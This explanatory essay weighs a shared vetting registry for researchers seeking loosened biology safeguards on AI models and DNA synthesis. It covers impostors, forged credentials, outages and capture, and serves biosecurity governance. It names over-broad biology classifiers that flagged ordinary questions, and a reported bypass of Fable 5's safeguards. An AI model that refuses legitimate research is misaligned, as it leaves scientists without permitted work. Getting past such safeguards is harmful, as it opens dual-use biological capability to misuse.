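# Centralized vetting registries for researchers as a single point of failure

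## How researchers are vetted for AI access, and what a shared registry would change

A centralized vetting registry is one organization's record of the researchers it has checked and approved, which several companies rely on instead of checking those researchers themselves. Such a registry is most clearly useful in biology, where some companies offer tools that speed up medical research but could also help someone make a weapon. These tools include general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude, specialised models that design proteins or predict how genomes behave, and services that make DNA to order. A provider is a company or institution that decides who may use such a tool.

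Each provider currently vets its own applicants. With a shared registry, a researcher who passed one check could work with every provider that relies on the registry, but so could an impostor who passed it. This makes the registry a potential single point of failure, meaning a part whose breakdown alone would defeat the whole system.

### Why providers restrict biology and then reopen it

Much of the knowledge that protects people from a disease would also help someone spread it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, gives the example of AI tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers need those predictions, and someone trying to design a worse variant would want them too. Anthropic, the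 company behind Claude, gave much the same reason for restricting its Fable 5 model. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Hindustan Times, it said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that someone could misuse that ability to help make a biological weapon. It is harder to establish how often anyone has tried. Anthropic reported in September that it had found cases in which its systems could have contributed to weapons work, but the claim met some skepticism, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

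The bluntest safeguard is a classifier, a second AI system that screens what passes between the user and the main model and blocks forbidden content. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which also flagged ordinary biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a narrower one needed more research, and that waiting for it would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. An August update cut the biology interventions by roughly 85 percent, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide that draws on Anthropic's documents. Even after the update, a question about virology, toxicology or molecular design could still go to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The classifier also misses some hazardous prompts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the safeguards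 refused 94.2 percent of those in its test set.

Better tuning will reduce both kinds of error, but a classifier that has only the text of a question must treat a virologist in a public-health laboratory and a person with a grudge alike if they type the same words. A provider that wants to give the virologist a full answer must find out something about her. This is why there are access programs, which loosen the safeguards for people or organizations that the provider has vetted.

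### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of applicants

OpenAI vets organizations through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. The applicant must show a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission, and the applicant must be willing to supply further documents before approval and while access lasts. Approved uses can range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work and supervised teaching, but a customer may do only what its approved application describes.

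Much of the form is a contract. The customer warrants that its answers are true and agrees to report any change to them. Giving a false answer or failing to report a change is a material breach. The customer also represents that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodically reviews who has access, runs background checks where appropriate, and has named a person responsible for watching for insider threats. If someone misuses the access or gains it without permission, the customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. OpenAI therefore relies on the employer to supervise individual scientists, and it relies in large part on the employer's own statements.

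This route gives access to OpenAI's mainline models. The form directs organizations that need the company's most capable biology models to a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI released in April 2026. A related program, Rosalind Biodefense, followed in late May; it sponsors vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and extends access to government partners, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before admitting an institution, OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, where the same information can be used to heal or harm, but the models still block material associated with weaponization, and OpenAI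 continues to monitor for abuse.

IntuitionLabs explain that Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.1, which only a small set of vetted organizations can use, are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards. In early September 2026, advanced researchers could get reduced biology safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic's invitation-only trial. IntuitionLabs note that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms, and that classifiers still run on Mythos 5.1, with a different threshold.

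In late August Anthropic also announced that it was working with the US government on a program to give life-sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and that the first participants had enrolled. A few days later, at the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the program as established and said it expected to open enrollment for scientists soon. Anthropic did not define the government's role in the August announcement. Officials might check applicants against records that no company can see, or they might only have advised on the criteria, and these two roles would have very different implications for central vetting. It is also unclear whether this program is the same as the Life Sciences Verification Program.

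Even within a single company, approval for one program may not carry over to another. In its August announcement, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats and asked each applicant to complete a form verifying that they lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution. A biologist who passes that check gets the subscription but must still go through the other program to get Fable's answers to professional biology questions.

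### NTI's four levels of risk

The companies' pages list who may apply and what applicants must promise, but give little detail about how reviewers decide. NTI's framework is more explicit. It covers biological AI tools, meaning models trained on biological data, many of which come from university groups with no vetting staff. Carter and Butchello sort these tools into four risk levels and match each level to a set of checks on the user. Users of a higher-risk tool must also pass the checks for the lower levels.

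They also distinguish two ways of giving access to a tool. A user who downloads the full model, including its weights (the numbers that training produced), can run it unobserved and remove any safeguards. API users connect to the model on the developer's servers and never get a copy of it, and the developer can watch for odd patterns of use, so the required check is one step lower.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Check before a full download | Check before use through an API |
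|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | None | None |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Working email address or phone number; affiliation with a relevant institution or group | None |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The above, plus firmer proof of identity and of a place in the scientific community | Email or phone; affiliation |
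| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The above, plus documents for a specific project | Firmer proof of identity and of a place in the scientific community |

The lightest check, familiar to most scientists, is to ask for an institutional email address, as the influenza genome database GISAID already does. To confirm identity more firmly, an AI developer might hold a video call or inspect a government document, then look for publications or conference appearances. In the strictest check, the developer reads the grant paperwork, asks whether the institution supports or oversees the project, and contacts a colleague who knows the researcher's plans. DNA synthesis companies go further for their riskiest orders and often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

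Two differences between this scheme and OpenAI's process affect what a registry would have to record. First, the scheme requires a check of project plans only when a user wants to download a level 4 tool. Customers use commercial models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's on the companies' or their partners' servers, so under this scheme nobody would have to verify their projects. OpenAI, however, ties access to the uses in an approved application. Second, NTI's checks mostly concern the person, while OpenAI's form mostly concerns the employer. A registry that only confirmed scientists' identities would not give OpenAI the information it asks for about insider controls.

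A harder problem is that documents alone can't settle whether an applicant is legitimate. Several of NTI's checks allow an applicant without publications or a well-known employer to offer "a reasonable explanation" instead. People at established, well-funded institutions pass tests of legitimacy easily, but several interviewees told Carter and Butchello that rigid criteria would shut out legitimate scientists elsewhere, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a human to weigh each case instead of an automated check. But flexible rules that admit honest applicants with unusual backgrounds can also help dishonest applicants with plausible explanations. According to the framework, these decisions "will ultimately depend on the good-faith judgments of those making the decisions," and the same would be true of any registry's decisions.

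No shared registry for AI access appears to be operating as of autumn 2026, though there are proposals for a credential that researchers could carry from one provider to the next. The companies describe their own separate programs. According to NTI's framework, small developers would struggle to keep up the stricter checks, and funders still need to build common platforms for managed access. Microsoft has worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) on tiered access to sensitive material, but only for the data and tools from a single study of DNA screening. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may bring the large companies closer together. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it, and Google DeepMind will seek to provide trusted access to its Gemini models, Hindustan Times reported. It is not yet known whether any of them would accept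 a common check there.

### One virologist under three designs

Teresa Quispe is a hypothetical virologist at a small public-health institute in Arequipa, Peru, where she studies the hantaviruses that rodents pass to people. For her next project, she needs access to products from four providers: two commercial AI models with their biology safeguards loosened, a protein-design tool hosted by a university group, and DNA fragments from a synthesis company.

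Under separate vetting, each provider checks every applicant itself and ignores what the others decided. Quispe sends her passport, her employment contract and a description of her project to four providers. Suppose three approve her, but the university group turns her down because it has never heard of her institute and finds the institute's website out of date. This is a mistaken refusal, the rejection of a legitimate researcher. She loses access to the design tool and perhaps some months, but she can still use the other three services.

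Under pooled vetting, she applies once to a vetting body, which several providers rely on to check who researchers are and whether their work is legitimate. A reviewer there examines her papers, calls the institute's director and approves her. The body then records in its registry her name, what she may access and the evidence behind the decision. All four providers accept the decision without asking for her passport again.

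A credential is a digitally signed statement that a person has passed a given level of vetting, and it lets anyone relying on that result confirm that it is real. It can carry the person's name or, for more privacy, a pseudonym. The issuer is whoever has the power to create valid credentials. The vetting body would probably be the issuer, though a separate organization could do it.

To sign an approval, the issuer writes a short statement, for instance that the holder passed level 3 checks in October 2026 and that the approval lapses after a year. A program combines this statement with the signing key, a very large secret number, to produce a signature, which is a string of digits that fits only that statement. The issuer also publishes a second number, the public key, which any provider can use to confirm in a fraction of a second that the signature came from the signing key and that nobody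 has changed the statement since. The public key does not let anyone create signatures.

A valid signature proves to the provider only that someone used the signing key. It verifies equally well whether a careful reviewer spent two days on Quispe's file, a careless one spent two minutes, or no reviewer saw it.

Layered vetting keeps the shared body and adds a check by each provider. The synthesis company might accept the credential as proof of Quispe's identity and employment, then ask why she needs these particular fragments. An AI company might accept it and ask about her institute's insider controls. She still avoids most of the paperwork. How much safety the extra check adds depends on whether the provider examines something new or just approves her after a glance at the credential, which a busy provider will be somewhat tempted to do.

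### How a registry can fail

A mistaken approval is a credential that the issuer grants, after an honest check, to someone it should have refused. Suppose a man claims to be Quispe's collaborator and presents a convincing letter from a real institute, and the reviewer believes him. If the four providers vet separately, he still has to deceive the other three, but if they pool their vetting, he gets access to all four. He may still not get everything he wants, because OpenAI keeps blocking weapons-related answers for the institutions it admits and Anthropic's classifiers keep running on Mythos. But the identity check, which was supposed to do what a classifier cannot, has failed for all four providers.

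A forged credential involves no honest check. An intruder who gains the use of the signing key, or a corrupt employee who already has it, can create a credential that every provider will accept as genuine. The registry may contain no entry for the holder, but a provider that verifies only the signature would not notice. An applicant who deceives a reviewer gets one approval, while someone who controls the key can keep producing credentials until the breach is discovered and providers stop trusting it.

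Someone who steals the registry's records gets Quispe's passport scan, her place of work and a record of which viruses she handles, along with the same details for everyone else on file, but no credential or model. The vetting body can replace a compromised signing key in a day or so, but it cannot change a virologist's specialty after a thief has learned it.

If the registry goes offline, providers must either refuse everyone until it returns or let people in without the usual check. Refusing everyone would stop Quispe's work on all four services, possibly in the middle of an outbreak. Signed credentials reduce this problem, because a provider that already has the public key can verify a signature without connecting to the registry. However, during the outage the provider cannot find out whether the vetting body has withdrawn a credential since issuing it.

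The remaining danger is that the registry's operators use it badly, even if it works as they intend. A vetting body could revoke Quispe's credential because of a diplomatic quarrel with Peru, because she criticised the body in public, or because her institute cannot pay a new fee. OpenAI already has similar power over its own program, where it may end a customer's access at its sole discretion. A customer that loses access to OpenAI's models can still apply to Anthropic, but if both companies relied on the same registry, Quispe would lose access to both when her credential was revoked.

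## The case for keeping vetting at each provider

The argument for separate vetting has four premises. An approval that every provider accepts is worth more to an impostor than one that only a single provider accepts. A more valuable approval attracts attackers with more money and patience. A vetting body's mistakes affect every provider that relies on it. And a provider that can rely on someone else's check will eventually stop making its own. If all four are true, each provider should keep checking applicants itself, even though honest scientists will have more forms to fill in.

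This version of the argument is reconstructed from general security engineering, where designers avoid relying on a single safeguard to protect many valuable things. The nearest published position is in *Know Your Scientist*, where Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) borrow from the rules that make banks identify their own customers. In their scheme, a university or company vouches for its researcher. The host of the AI tool, their term for the provider, decides which institutions to trust, screens the model's output and monitors how the researcher uses it over time. They write that the scheme works "precisely because responsibility is distributed rather than centralized".

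The paper does not propose fully separate vetting, though. Under its scheme, hosts leave most of the identity check to the institution, so a university that vouches for the wrong person can mislead every host that trusts it. For the riskiest models, the paper suggests considering having a federal agency vet individual researchers while hosts continue monitoring. The paper is good support for keeping some check at each provider, but much weaker support for having each provider repeat all the vetting.

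### Which premises need evidence

Providers that rely on one body to vet researchers share its mistakes by definition. If that body approves an impostor, the damage depends on how many providers rely on it and how many of them would have caught the impostor themselves.

An approval shared across providers is worth at least as much as an approval from one, since someone with access to four services can ignore three of them, but how much more it is worth has to be measured. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 language models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse from the general public. The most permissive model answered 95.2 percent of them, and six models together answered 97.5 percent, so the other five added only 2.3 percentage points. Stricter models overlapped less: using Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside GPT-5.5 raised the number of prompts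 answered by 9.3 percent over GPT-5.5 alone. The test covered the public versions of these models and recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer would work in a laboratory. Still, the results suggest that a second chatbot is worth fairly little to someone who already has one.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself and a higher one when the same user can also order synthetic DNA, because synthesis turns a design into a physical molecule. A credential that covered all four of Teresa Quispe's providers, including the synthesis company, would therefore tempt an impostor far more than one that covered only the AI models. The argument against concentrating vetting in one registry is strongest when the registry spans different kinds of service, which is also when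 it would save Quispe the most paperwork.

The premise that a shared registry would attract better-resourced attackers also needs evidence, and there is little while no such registry exists. It is plausible, because someone prepared to spend a year building a false career will prefer the approval that the most providers accept. If a government backs him, vetting may not stop him, since Feldman and colleagues concede that well-resourced states can set up front institutions and that their scheme mainly deters lone actors. Pooling could therefore attract the people whom vetting is worst at stopping. However, Chan and colleagues note that AI may give states less relative help than it gives weaker groups, because states already have the expertise, although even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

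The argument depends most on the premise that providers will stop checking researchers themselves. Even if the other three premises hold, providers could address the concern by adding their own checks to the shared credential. They would have to reject the credential altogether only if those checks would eventually lapse. The incentives do point that way, because reviewers cost money and a provider that admits an impostor can blame the registry. Feldman and colleagues even present something similar as an attraction for hosts, whose exposure to risk falls when institutions do the vetting.

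That is evidence about incentives, and providers might respond to them differently. A company that no longer has to inspect passports could have the same staff monitor what approved users do. Nobody has compared separate and layered vetting for AI access, so the choice between them rests largely on a guess about how companies behave when they have an excuse to do less. Separate vetting also relies on a guess that a forged letter that fools one provider's reviewer won't fool reviewers at the others.

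### What a provider knows that a registry does not

A provider knows what its own model will do, and models differ widely. Across the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, the share of hazardous prompts refused ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent. Some refusal rates also changed within weeks. When they retested four models in early July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed at about 95 percent.

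These are safeguards for the general public, so they don't measure what a vetted user would get. But they make it doubtful that "passed level 3 checks" could mean the same thing at four companies, or at one company in May and in July. A company that loosens its model's safeguards can tighten its access conditions the same day, while a central registry would first have to learn of the change. Feldman and colleagues therefore let each host set its own vetting standard, lower for a small protein model and much higher for one that can design whole genomes.

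The provider also sees what people do after it grants them access. Suppose a researcher says she is developing an influenza vaccine, and the model produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. Under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, the system would flag the output and a reviewer would clear it because it fits her stated purpose. The same output from someone who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes would get a closer review. Even cruder signals can help. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that the number or pattern of a user's queries could reveal unusual use, and heavy users might have to pass further verification.

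A provider can do all this without seeing a passport, so the argument from conduct is really an argument for monitoring. But monitoring requires the provider to know what the researcher said she was doing, and a credential designed for privacy may not include that information. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026), a prototype credential from an April hackathon, shows the provider a pseudonym, the approved kinds of use, a trust tier and an expiry date, while the full application stays with the issuer. A provider with only this information would have trouble noticing that a researcher had moved from studying mitochondria to studying influenza, so it would itself have to ask her about her project.

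Each provider also sees only the requests made to its own service. Someone who spreads suspicious requests over several DNA companies may look harmless to each, and Chan and colleagues think that sharing information between providers could expose them. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a list of the people and institutions they have removed. Providers could do that and still approve applicants separately. A wrong entry on the shared list would shut an honest scientist out of every provider, but it would not help an impostor get approved.

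### When the shared gate goes down

On 14 December 2020, Google's central identity service failed for about 47 minutes, and people around the world could not sign in to Gmail, YouTube or Google Drive. Gmail and YouTube were still running, but they could not verify users' identities without the service. According to Google's incident report, an automated system that allots computing capacity had misread the identity service's usage as zero and cut its allowance. The service could then no longer update its account data, and Google had designed it to reject requests when that data was out of date.

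When a vetting registry goes down, providers can refuse everyone until it comes back, which engineers call failing closed, or admit everyone, which they call failing open. Failing open would let Quispe keep working, but anyone able to knock the registry offline could remove the check at every provider. Failing closed would lock her out of all four services she uses. With separate vetting, a breakdown in the synthesis company's checks would leave her with the other three.

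The usual reply is that providers can keep a recent copy of whatever they need from the registry. In Chew's prototype, a provider verifies a credential's signature and also checks a list of credentials that the issuer has withdrawn. The provider may use its copy of the list for five minutes. After that, it refuses everybody if it can't fetch a fresh one. An outage as long as Google's would therefore lock researchers out for 42 minutes or more.

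If providers could use a copy of the registry's list for a full day, most researchers would never notice a 47-minute outage. But a credential withdrawn at nine in the morning might keep working until nine the next morning. This delay is riskier for some providers than for others. A synthesis company takes days to make and ship an order, so it can accept the order using yesterday's list and check again before shipping. An AI company answers within seconds and cannot take the answer back, so it has more reason to insist on a fresh list, or to move users to a less capable model until one arrives.

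Chew tested the prototype on invented applicants with a locally hosted list, so the test offers no evidence about how a real registry would handle a failure. Caching is a familiar technique, however, and should cover outages of a few hours. It would not help much if the registry went down for weeks, because every provider's copy would expire. It also would not help a new applicant, who would have to wait.

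### When someone takes over the gate

Capture is harder to prevent through design. A government or a dominant company might use a registry to exclude people for reasons unrelated to safety. The closest recent case did not involve a registry. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic shut out all its customers from both models, Americans included, because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reported.

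The order was not a clear case of capture, since the government cited national security after Amazon researchers reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, Anthropic objected that officials had given no detailed explanation and only verbal evidence of what it considered a narrow bypass. Whoever was right, the order sorted people by nationality and made no exception for a foreign biologist whom Anthropic had already approved for Mythos 5.

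With a shared registry that held passport scans, Anthropic could have identified its foreign customers, cut off Quispe, and kept its American customers. That would have been less disruptive overall, and probably easier to keep in place, since fewer people with influence in Washington would have lost anything. The order also covered only two models, so Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. The same order sent to a registry could have affected every provider that relied on the registry.

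Separate vetting only partly protects against government orders, because a government can send one to each company. It would have to send more orders, though, and more companies could object. A provider in another country might also be free to ignore an American order, unless it had agreed to accept an American registry's decisions.

Some of the scientists Carter and Butchello interviewed said that researchers abroad might find it difficult to use a platform run by a US national laboratory or another part of the US government. One said that scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A government role in one provider's vetting is no longer hypothetical, given the government partnership announced in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

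The concern about commercial capture rests only on an argument from incentives. OpenAI requires a service agreement for its special access program, which is an ordinary business condition while other providers do their own vetting. If OpenAI vetted researchers for every provider, a similar condition could make scientists become its customers before they could use a competitor's model.

A registry could give rejected researchers a right of appeal, with written reasons and a decision by someone who did not make the first one. Separate vetting doesn't handle appeals especially well. OpenAI's biology terms set out no appeal against a suspension, and Feldman and colleagues leave appeals for each host to work out. A registry with a working appeals panel might treat Quispe more fairly than four companies without one. But the panel could not overrule a government. Chew's prototype forbids its review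 software to use nationality as a signal, which is a sensible guard against prejudice but would not protect researchers from an export-control order. Anthropic obeyed the June order even though it thought the order was a mistake.

Independent governance goes further, because no single company could write the criteria to suit itself if scientists, providers and several countries all had seats on the registry's board. The board would still have to obey the law wherever the registry was based, and it would have to be built from scratch. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and Griffin consider related shared infrastructure for recording how people use design tools. They conclude that the lack of governance structures to operate it is a bigger obstacle than the technology, and they recommend that policymakers commission a governance design before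 anyone invests more in the technology. For a vetting registry, that would mean deciding who appoints the board, which governments can give it orders and who hears appeals, all before the first provider agrees to rely on it.

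## The case for pooling vetting in one well-defended body

Vetting is expensive even before the first applicant arrives. A vetting body has to train investigators, guard passport scans and project plans, protect the signing key around the clock, and get legal access to official data such as immigration and criminal records. Most of these costs stay about the same whether fifty people apply or five thousand. A body that vets for every provider can spread them over every applicant, while a university group with one protein-design tool has to cover them alone and will probably spend too little on vetting.

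As an invented example, suppose two reviewers and a part-time security engineer cost a small provider $400,000 a year. With 50 applicants, it would spend $8,000 on each. A registry with 9,000 applicants and $4 million a year for investigators, security staff and lawyers would spend about $444 on each, but it could be much better defended because its total budget would be ten times as large.

Supporters of pooling can argue that four weak checks may stop fewer impostors than one strong check, especially if an impostor needs only one provider and can pick the most careless. They can still accept that a shared approval is more useful to an impostor and that a mistake at the registry does damage in more places.

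### When the alternative is no check

The closest published version of this position is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay about companies that make DNA to order from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. To confirm that a customer is legitimate, a company has to check publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. Until recently, this took so much labor that some smaller companies did no screening at all. IFP favors a centralized credential that would work at both DNA companies and AI platforms.

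If IFP is right about small companies, then without a shared check there would often be no check at all. The biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande helped model how an attacker might try to buy DNA when some companies don't screen. In the model, the attacker may give up beforehand, find a company that doesn't screen, slip past one that does, or try again after a refusal. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent made little difference, because the attacker could still go elsewhere. Once the share passed 50 to 60 percent, screening quickly became effective.

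A shared vetting body could therefore add more protection than is lost by ending separate checks, if it made checks cheap enough for the laggards. However, IFP's published results cover only mail-order genes, and the screening in the model checks the DNA sequence as well as the customer, so the results can't show how much of the benefit comes from vetting people.

IFP also recommends keeping attackers unsure which companies screen, and warns against publishing a list of those that do. This fits badly with a registry, because researchers would need to know which providers accept their credential, and a list of those providers would direct attackers to the rest.

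The essay also discloses that it was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that is supporting work on a credential of this kind. Sentinel Bio also paid for Carter and Butchello's framework, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate funders.

AI is making the checks themselves much cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted review cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. If a researcher applies to three companies, sharing a single check would save $28.08 with human reviewers but only $2.36 with AI assistance. At those prices, saving reviewers' time is a weak reason to build a registry. Fixed costs are a better reason, because AI still can't give a small company the right to search police records.

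### What small developers told NTI

Carter and Butchello looked at six organizations that had tried or considered managed access, and interviewed 15 other people about their proposals. Many interviewees thought that the lightest check, an email address and an institutional affiliation, would not burden users much. Maintaining it for years is harder for developers with few resources or high staff turnover. A graduate student might build the registration page and then leave, with nobody assigned to answer new requests. Checks for higher-risk tools take more judgment, and developers would need extra money and continuing support to do them.

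The six case studies offer the closest thing to a comparison of large and small defenders. The smaller organizations cited hosting fees, legal bills for licensing agreements, and the staff time each new user would take. People at US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures for verifying users. These are the organizations' own assessments of their capacity, and Carter and Butchello did not measure whether the laboratories let fewer impostors through or lost fewer records. The case studies therefore support the claim that large bodies have the resources to vet users, but not the stronger claim that they vet them better.

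Academic developers may also have little reason to try a managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that those committees reward open code and open model weights. Most would not see a managed release as a meaningful contribution, and the developer would still have to pay for long-term hosting. A shared body could cover that cost, but a young scientist's career would still benefit more from putting the model online for anyone to download.

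One of the six cases counts against pooling. A small foundation that shares biological datasets gives access to partners who ask by email, and has felt no need for formal verification because it mostly works with people it already knows. Its controls mainly protect unpublished data, so the case doesn't show whether informal vetting is adequate for biosecurity. Still, a colleague of ten years knows things about a researcher that an investigator with a file does not. But vetting through personal acquaintance fails once strangers start applying, as they would for any widely useful tool.

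Carter and Butchello think shared platforms would make vetting more efficient and consistent, but their interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to set up and maintain. NTI's platforms may also run the AI tools, so a registry that only vetted people would avoid most of the computing costs, though it would still have to pay its reviewers every year.

Their evidence doesn't clearly favor a single body, either. They suggest that a platform could grow out of an existing community, such as scientists who share a funder, where membership would help show that a user is legitimate. They think this would especially suit higher-risk tools, whose reviewers need to know about particular people and projects. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own tools. Several bodies of that size could afford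 proper staff, so no single body would need to vet the whole field.

The interviews also show a conflict between capacity and trust. US national laboratories sounded best prepared to run a platform, but interviewees thought a host of that kind could deter scientists abroad.

### One file in place of four

Suppose a man tells an AI company that he designs vaccines for poultry, and tells a DNA company that he runs a diagnostics start-up. Each story might seem plausible on its own. A body that received both applications could notice that they had the same passport number or the same face, and ask him to explain.

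This advantage is limited because under pooled vetting the man would apply only once and need only one story. The registry would catch him mainly if it refused him and he reapplied with a new employer or name, and then only if something in his file, such as his fingerprints, stayed the same. Providers that vet separately could also catch him by sharing a list of the people they have refused.

IFP also expects a shared credential to reveal suspicious activity across vendors. For that to work, providers would have to keep telling the registry, or some other common body, what approved researchers order and ask for, because a single check at the start would not reveal such activity.

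Pooling would also hold every applicant to the same standard. No law requires screening across the European Economic Area, and RAND reports that some DNA companies there verify their customers voluntarily while others do not. With a registry, Teresa Quispe would not satisfy three providers and fail a fourth with the same documents. But providers can also follow a common standard while each vets its own customers. According to IFP, two biosecurity and engineering-biology groups are already drafting a minimum standard for checking customers, which governments could adopt and require each company to follow.

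The privacy gain is more direct. Quispe would not have to trust the university group to store her passport safely, but she would rely much more on the registry's storage.

An outside body may also be a better judge than the provider. A start-up that builds its own drug-design models may not want to show OpenAI its project plans, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to delay the application. An independent body could employ reviewers who know the field and have no stake in which company wins. It would accredit the start-up's scientists, and OpenAI would still decide what accredited users may do with its models. This is a good reason to take vetting away from providers, but it supports having two or three competing accreditors just as well as having one.

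### The FBI's checks on pathogen researchers

The United States has vetted biologists through one central scheme for two decades. Anyone who wants to work with dangerous agents such as Ebola virus, anthrax or ricin needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. The FBI checks each person through a security risk assessment. The applicant submits a form and fingerprints, analysts search government records for legal grounds to exclude the person, and the FBI sends the result to the program, which grants or denies access.

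No company could make the searches the FBI makes to vet researchers. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts consult criminal and immigration records, military fingerprint data, Canadian police files, mental-health records held by the defense and veterans' departments, and classified databases that include ongoing investigations. The checking continues after approval, and the FBI gets an automatic notice if police arrest the researcher.

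At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had current approval. That year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, compared with 10 to 30 a year from 2015 to 2023. From the start of the scheme to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments.

| Reason for refusal in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
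| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful use of a controlled substance | 3 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| Formal finding of mental incapacity | 1 |

Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. The law also excludes people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, but nobody was refused on those grounds in 2024.

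Judging by these figures, a central body can check thousands of specialists, keep monitoring them afterwards and turn very few away. An early review by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the U.S. Department of Justice, found that the FBI, which is part of the department, was managing the assessments effectively. The FBI had set targets for processing applications and was monitoring its progress toward them.

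The figures are much less useful for judging whether the checks keep out dangerous people. If one application in 10,000 came from someone who meant harm, the 88,536 assessments would have included about nine of them, and the total of 500 restrictions would be much the same whether the FBI had stopped all nine or none. The program received no reports of stolen agents in 2024, which is consistent with good vetting but also with few people trying to steal them. Measuring mistaken approvals would require finding people who passed but should have failed.

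The FBI also has an easier question to answer, because records usually show whether someone has a felony conviction or a valid visa. This may be why appeals fail. Deciding whether a virologist at a little-known institute has a sound reason to use a powerful model takes judgment, because no database contains the answer. A registry for AI access that copied the FBI's method would have a low refusal rate, but it would not assess applicants' reasons for wanting access, which is the hardest part of the job.

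The Select Agent Program examines the work separately from the personal check. A laboratory has to register, describe what it plans to do and where, and pass an inspection before its staff can begin. The program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year. Because the personal check is only one layer of vetting, its record is better evidence for layered vetting than for letting a single approval grant access to everything.

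One feature does closely resemble a shared registry. A scientist with a current assessment can get access at a second institution, perhaps as a guest researcher, without another assessment. At the end of 2024, the 8,902 people held 9,225 access approvals, so at most 323 of them, under 4 percent, were using one assessment in more than one place. The arrangement works, but few people need it. Demand would probably be higher among AI users, who can switch providers in an afternoon, and a bad approval would probably give access to more places.

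### Does a bigger budget buy better vetting?

Money pays for investigators and security engineers, but it doesn't ensure an organization uses them well. The US government, which has more to spend than any AI company's vetting team, lost millions of its personnel records to intruders, and some contractors rushed the background investigations it paid for.

The FBI scheme has milder versions of the same problem. In July 2024, about twenty years after the assessments began, the FBI still did not accept electronic fingerprints or electronic signatures. Applicants had to initial each page of a form and send it with a signed fingerprint card. The bureau planned to modernize both, but it had little competitive reason to hurry, since a scientist who disliked the process could not apply to another agency instead.

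Laboratory registration can be slower still. The Federal Select Agent Program considered 15 new applications in 2024, and 12 of them dated from earlier years. It approved one that had arrived in 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since a laboratory must meet every requirement before it can open. But an AI registry with waits of even a few months would not keep up with providers that release new models several times a year.

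A central standard also applies its odd rules to everyone. The FBI can exclude a scientist for using marijuana in the past year even if she lives in a state where it is legal. Someone with a US work permit but no visa or permanent residence is also ineligible. Congress may have had its reasons, but a registry with a rule like this would bar a researcher from every provider, whereas under separate vetting the rule would bar her only from the provider that used it.

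The FBI differs from a small developer mostly in its legal authority. A private registry with the FBI's budget could hire the same analysts, but it could not search classified investigations or get a notice when police arrest someone. It would need a government partner for that, and such a partnership could put off scientists abroad.

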